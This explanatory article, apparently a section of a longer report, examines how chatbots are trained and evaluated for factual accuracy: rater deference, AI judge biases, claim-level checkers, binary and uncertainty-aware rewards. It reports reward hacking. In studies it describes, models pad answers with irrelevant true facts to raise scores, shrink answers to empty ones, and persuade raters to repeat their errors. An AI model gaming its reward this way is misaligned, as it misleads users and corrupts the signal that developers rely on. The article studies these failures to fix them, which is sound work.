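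Raters with assistance were again more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short rationale for each. On items that Sonnet had got wrong when tested alone, raters' accuracy was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without. On one set of factual questions, their overall accuracy was 26.3 points lower with help. The assistant had no web search, so it gave raters persuasive answers without the independent evidence that had helped in Jain and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared separate groups of ratings and did not establish that the assistance caused the differences.

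### AI judges

If raters tend to follow an AI's verdict, a developer might prefer to use the AI alone. AI judges are fast and cheap, and the AI fact-checker was more accurate than the crowdworkers on Jain and colleagues' sentences. But that fact-checker searched the web and checked individual claims, whereas many AI judges give a general opinion of the whole answer, as a hurried rater would.

Training a chatbot to get higher ratings from an AI judge can make it less accurate. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, using a judge that rated answers from 0 to 10. The share of incorrect claims in the model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, although it made slightly fewer errors on short questions. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

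Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, list 12 biases that can affect AI judges. Several match those found in human raters:

- a preference for longer answers
- a preference for answers that cite authorities, whether or not they are correct
- a preference for confident wording over expressions of doubt
- a preference for agreement with the user
- a preference for attractive formatting.

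The list also includes odder effects. For example, a judge may favour the second of two answers if the text between them reads "wait, let me think about it", as though the second answer corrected the first.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish these biases from errors of knowledge or reasoning. A judge that prefers answer A because its training text repeated the Great Wall legend has made an error, whereas a judge that prefers A only after someone adds "undoubtedly" has a bias. A developer can find biases by changing only an answer's style and checking whether the verdict changes. Zhou and colleagues reduced the biases without much loss of general ability by training judges on pairs in which the losing answer had a tempting but irrelevant feature, though this training doesn't give a judge any facts it lacks.

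A second AI judge may not catch the mistakes of the first. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. This is a reason to keep some human raters even when they are less accurate than the AI. But people and AI judges can share a bias, and combining them would not protect against a long, confident wrong answer that appealed to both.

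### Claim-by-claim checks

Checking individual claims replaces a general impression with many narrower judgments. FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), two methods for evaluating long answers, both use language models and retrieved documents to do this. Suppose a chatbot replies that the Great Wall is in China, is thousands of kilometres long and is visible from the Moon. The procedure has four steps:

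1. Split the answer into separate claims. This answer contains three, about the wall's location, length and visibility.
2. Retrieve evidence for each claim, from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or from a web search.
3. Label each claim as supported or not. The claims about location and length pass, and the claim about visibility fails if the evidence is good.
4. Combine the labels into one score. Here two out of three claims are supported, so precision is 67%.

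The answer scores two-thirds even though it is wrong about the only thing the user asked. Seven more true facts about the wall would raise its precision to 90%. Precision may be acceptable for measuring the average quality of long answers, but it is a poor reward for a direct question. A developer could fix this by giving more weight to the claim that answers the question.

Checking facts is much cheaper and faster than it once was. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate that having people check one long answer costs $4. VeriScore, a newer automatic method that uses Google Search, originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen's team cut this to under five seconds by processing claims in parallel on 32 powerful graphics processors, which made it fast enough to use during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids live searches by using a prepared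 checklist of facts and a separate model that estimates whether claims are true.

Like WebGPT's raters, an automatic checker can label a popular error as supported because web pages repeat it. It can also reject a true claim because its search missed the right page, so obscure facts may lose reward. The chatbot may then learn to stick to facts that are easy to look up.

### Short and irrelevant answers

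A reward for precision alone gives the chatbot no reason to say much. Suppose it is 99% sure of one claim and 80% sure of nine others, and these figures are accurate. Giving only the first claim has an expected precision of 99%, while giving all ten has:

(0.99 + 9 × 0.80)/10 = 82%

The longer answer contains about eight true claims instead of one, but it gets a lower reward. Leaving out doubtful claims is sometimes right, but a precision reward favours it even when the user needs a full explanation. If the reward only penalises false claims, an empty answer gets a perfect score.

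The formula Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used partly prevents this because it divides by T + 1 instead of T, so one true claim scores 1/2 and ten true claims score 10/11. This may be why their model gave more supported claims even when trained on that term alone. But the formula works badly for questions that need only a short answer. A correct "no" to the Great Wall question would score 0.50, while a false "yes" padded with nine true facts would score 9/11, or 0.82. The researchers designed the formula for answers with dozens of claims, where the extra 1 matters much less.

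Rewarding the number of supported claims leads to padding. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The quality term was meant to discourage such answers, but it depends on a language model to detect that the extra facts don't help.

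*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) suggests that padding is still common. It compared several published methods and found that, for every method that answered at length, about two-fifths of the long answers contained true claims that did not address the question. The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of these claims because its relevance term was too weak to offset them, while the FAITH reward favored short answers. Higher scores under these rewards therefore do not by themselves show that a chatbot has become more accurate.

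A better measure would include coverage, the share of relevant true facts that the answer contains. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* aims to reward both coverage and truth. For the Great Wall, a checklist might require the answer to say that the wall is not visible and why. Nobody can list every relevant fact for every question, so the method uses verified facts that the original model already states. It may therefore do little to encourage the chatbot to include facts it has not yet learned.

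### One reward for an error-free answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues went back to a simple score for the whole answer. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They first collect up to ten web pages for each training question. During training, a search program selects the most relevant passages, and a language model compares them with the whole answer in one step. This processed answers two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately.

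The padded false answer about the Great Wall now gets a reward of 0 if the passages contradict it, and the short correct answer gets 1. "I don't know" also gets 1 because it contradicts nothing. The KL penalty discourages the chatbot from saying "I don't know" when it already tends to give the right answer.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters. The last column gives its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score, which comes from an AI judge.

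| Reward used in training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| AI judge's rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The binary reward reduced errors most and hardly changed the AlpacaEval score, whereas the VeriScore reward lowered that score sharply. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the drop was in false claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues also helped to limit side effects by stopping training if any general ability fell by more than 10%.

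A binary reward still favors short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors, and one with 30 claims has a 21% chance. When the researchers set the KL penalty too low in one test, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The binary reward also penalizes a wrong middle initial as much as a dangerous medical error.

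The reward depends on the checker finding a contradiction, so a false claim passes if the documents don't cover it. The legend about the Great Wall could also pass if every retrieved page repeats it, and the correct answer B would then contradict the documents and receive 0.

### A score for admitting uncertainty

Most tests give a chatbot no reason to admit that it doesn't know. When a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) looked at ten widely used tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

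Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and stating it in each question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the chatbot has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, so answering pays only when the chatbot is more than 75% confident. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which doesn't match its own formula. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

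| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A chatbot that is 60% confident that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon should therefore say yes at the lowest threshold and "I don't know" at the other two. If it is wrongly 95% confident, it should say yes at all three. The rule discourages guesses, but it can't prevent a confident false answer until training on correctly marked answers has lowered that confidence.

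Those marks can't come from raters' impressions. If the developer counted each of the five raters' choices as a judgment of which answer was correct, answer A would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 at t = 0.75, and answer B would average 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. "I don't know" would score highest, at 0, and the chatbot would learn to withhold the correct answer because the raters disagreed.

Kalai and colleagues proposed their rule for tests, but Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, which matches the rule at t = 0.5. Their training algorithm compares several answers to the same question. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward gives an error and "I don't know" the same score, whereas this reward gives "I don't know" a higher one.

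The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents available. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward that doesn't penalise "I don't know" | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

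Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the new one halved the errors but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Whether that is worth it depends on how harmful errors are. When the trained model did answer, it was right about 74% of the time, so at t = 0.75 it would still score slightly below a model that always said "I don't know".

A model that knows little can end up refusing to answer nearly every question. On MuSiQue, a set of harder questions, a Qwen model without retrieved documents originally got 7.9% right and 76.7% wrong. After training, it got 3.6% right and 5.3% wrong, and said "I don't know" to the remaining 91% or so. That is sensible under this reward, but a chatbot that could search for the answer might serve users better.

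In longer answers, the chatbot can express uncertainty about individual claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has a model state its confidence in each claim, then uses those figures to decide which claims stay in the final answer. The model might keep the claim that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon and drop an uncertain figure for its width. The reward also covers relevance and whether claims can be verified, because otherwise the model could easily avoid mistakes by removing every interesting detail.

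Adding an ordinary preference reward can undo these incentives. In Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria's experiment, people's choices implied a preference score 0.77 higher for a confident falsehood than for an honest admission of ignorance. A developer who added Kalai and colleagues' rule to that score would have to give the rule a weight above 0.77 at t = 0.5, or above 0.26 at t = 0.75, for the admission to score higher than the falsehood.

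### Developers' current practice

Public documents only partly show which of these remedies companies use in their products. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends combining human and AI labels and warns that a persuasive AI explanation could lead raters to defer to the AI every time. Jain and colleagues say that, as of 2025, human input helps train AI raters and human judgments are still used for evaluation. They do not say how much human and AI judgments each contribute to the reward for any particular chatbot.

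OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't give the weights of the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell whether an accuracy signal is strong enough to outweigh users' preference for confident or flattering answers.

Published research is weak evidence of what companies do in their products. Meta's researchers have released code for claim-by-claim rewards and for TruthRL, which shows that the company has tested both methods, but not that its chatbots use either. Kalai and colleagues' proposal doesn't show that OpenAI penalises errors this way in training. To judge a company's approach, outsiders would need to know which accuracy checks it uses, how it combines them with raters' preferences and how often the checks are wrong.
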